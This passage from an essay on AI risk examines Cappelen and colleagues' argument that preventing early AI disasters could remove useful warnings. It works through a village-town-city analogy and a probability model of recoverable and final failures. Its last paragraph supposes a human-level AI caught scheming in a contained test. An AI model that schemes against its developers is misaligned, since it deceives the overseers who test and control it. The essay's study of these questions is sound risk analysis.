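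The argument also covers only the first failure, although people care about the total harm. Cappelen and colleagues consider this objection using the example of a terrorist who plans to destroy a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack kills 15 times as many people, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000, so you should obviously save it.

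They answer that with AI the later disasters may not be inevitable, and an early one might frighten people into preventing them. This answer is better than it first appears, because if losing the village made the attacks on the town and the city just half a percentage point less likely, it would save more people than it killed. But a disaster could also make the later attacks more likely, by weakening the government or starting a war, and an increase of half a percentage point would matter just as much. Saving the village might also teach people how to protect the town.

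In the two-stage calculation, safety work does harm only if it prevents a disaster that would have been a very effective warning. In an example where r1 is 10% and r2 is 20%, a project lowers r1 to 9% and the chance of a recoverable disaster from 20% to 10%. If such a disaster would have no effect on r2, the project raises overall survival by 0.8 percentage points. If the disaster would scare people into lowering r2 to 15%, the gain shrinks to about 0.36 points. The project does harm only if the disaster would lower r2 from 20% to below about 11%.

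Early disasters are too unreliable as warnings to justify that expectation. People may blame a disaster on one careless company, or fix the fault that caused it and carry on. A government might respond by building more powerful AI for its defence.

If the argument worked, it would count mainly against safety work on human-level AI. Measures that prevent limited disasters at that level would be dangerous because the first failure would then come from a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues note that a climber who is already high enough to die would not make her fall any worse by climbing higher. Similarly, once AI can kill everyone, postponing its first failure adds little to the harm, unless a stronger AI could do something even worse than extinction.

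But safety research can provide a warning without a disaster. If a developer catches a human-level AI scheming in a contained test and publishes the evidence, governments learn about the danger before anyone dies. Developers need fairly good control of a system to collect such evidence safely, so the work that postpones a disaster may also persuade people to slow down. A laboratory result is easier to dismiss than 10,000 deaths, though, particularly for a company that wants to release the model.
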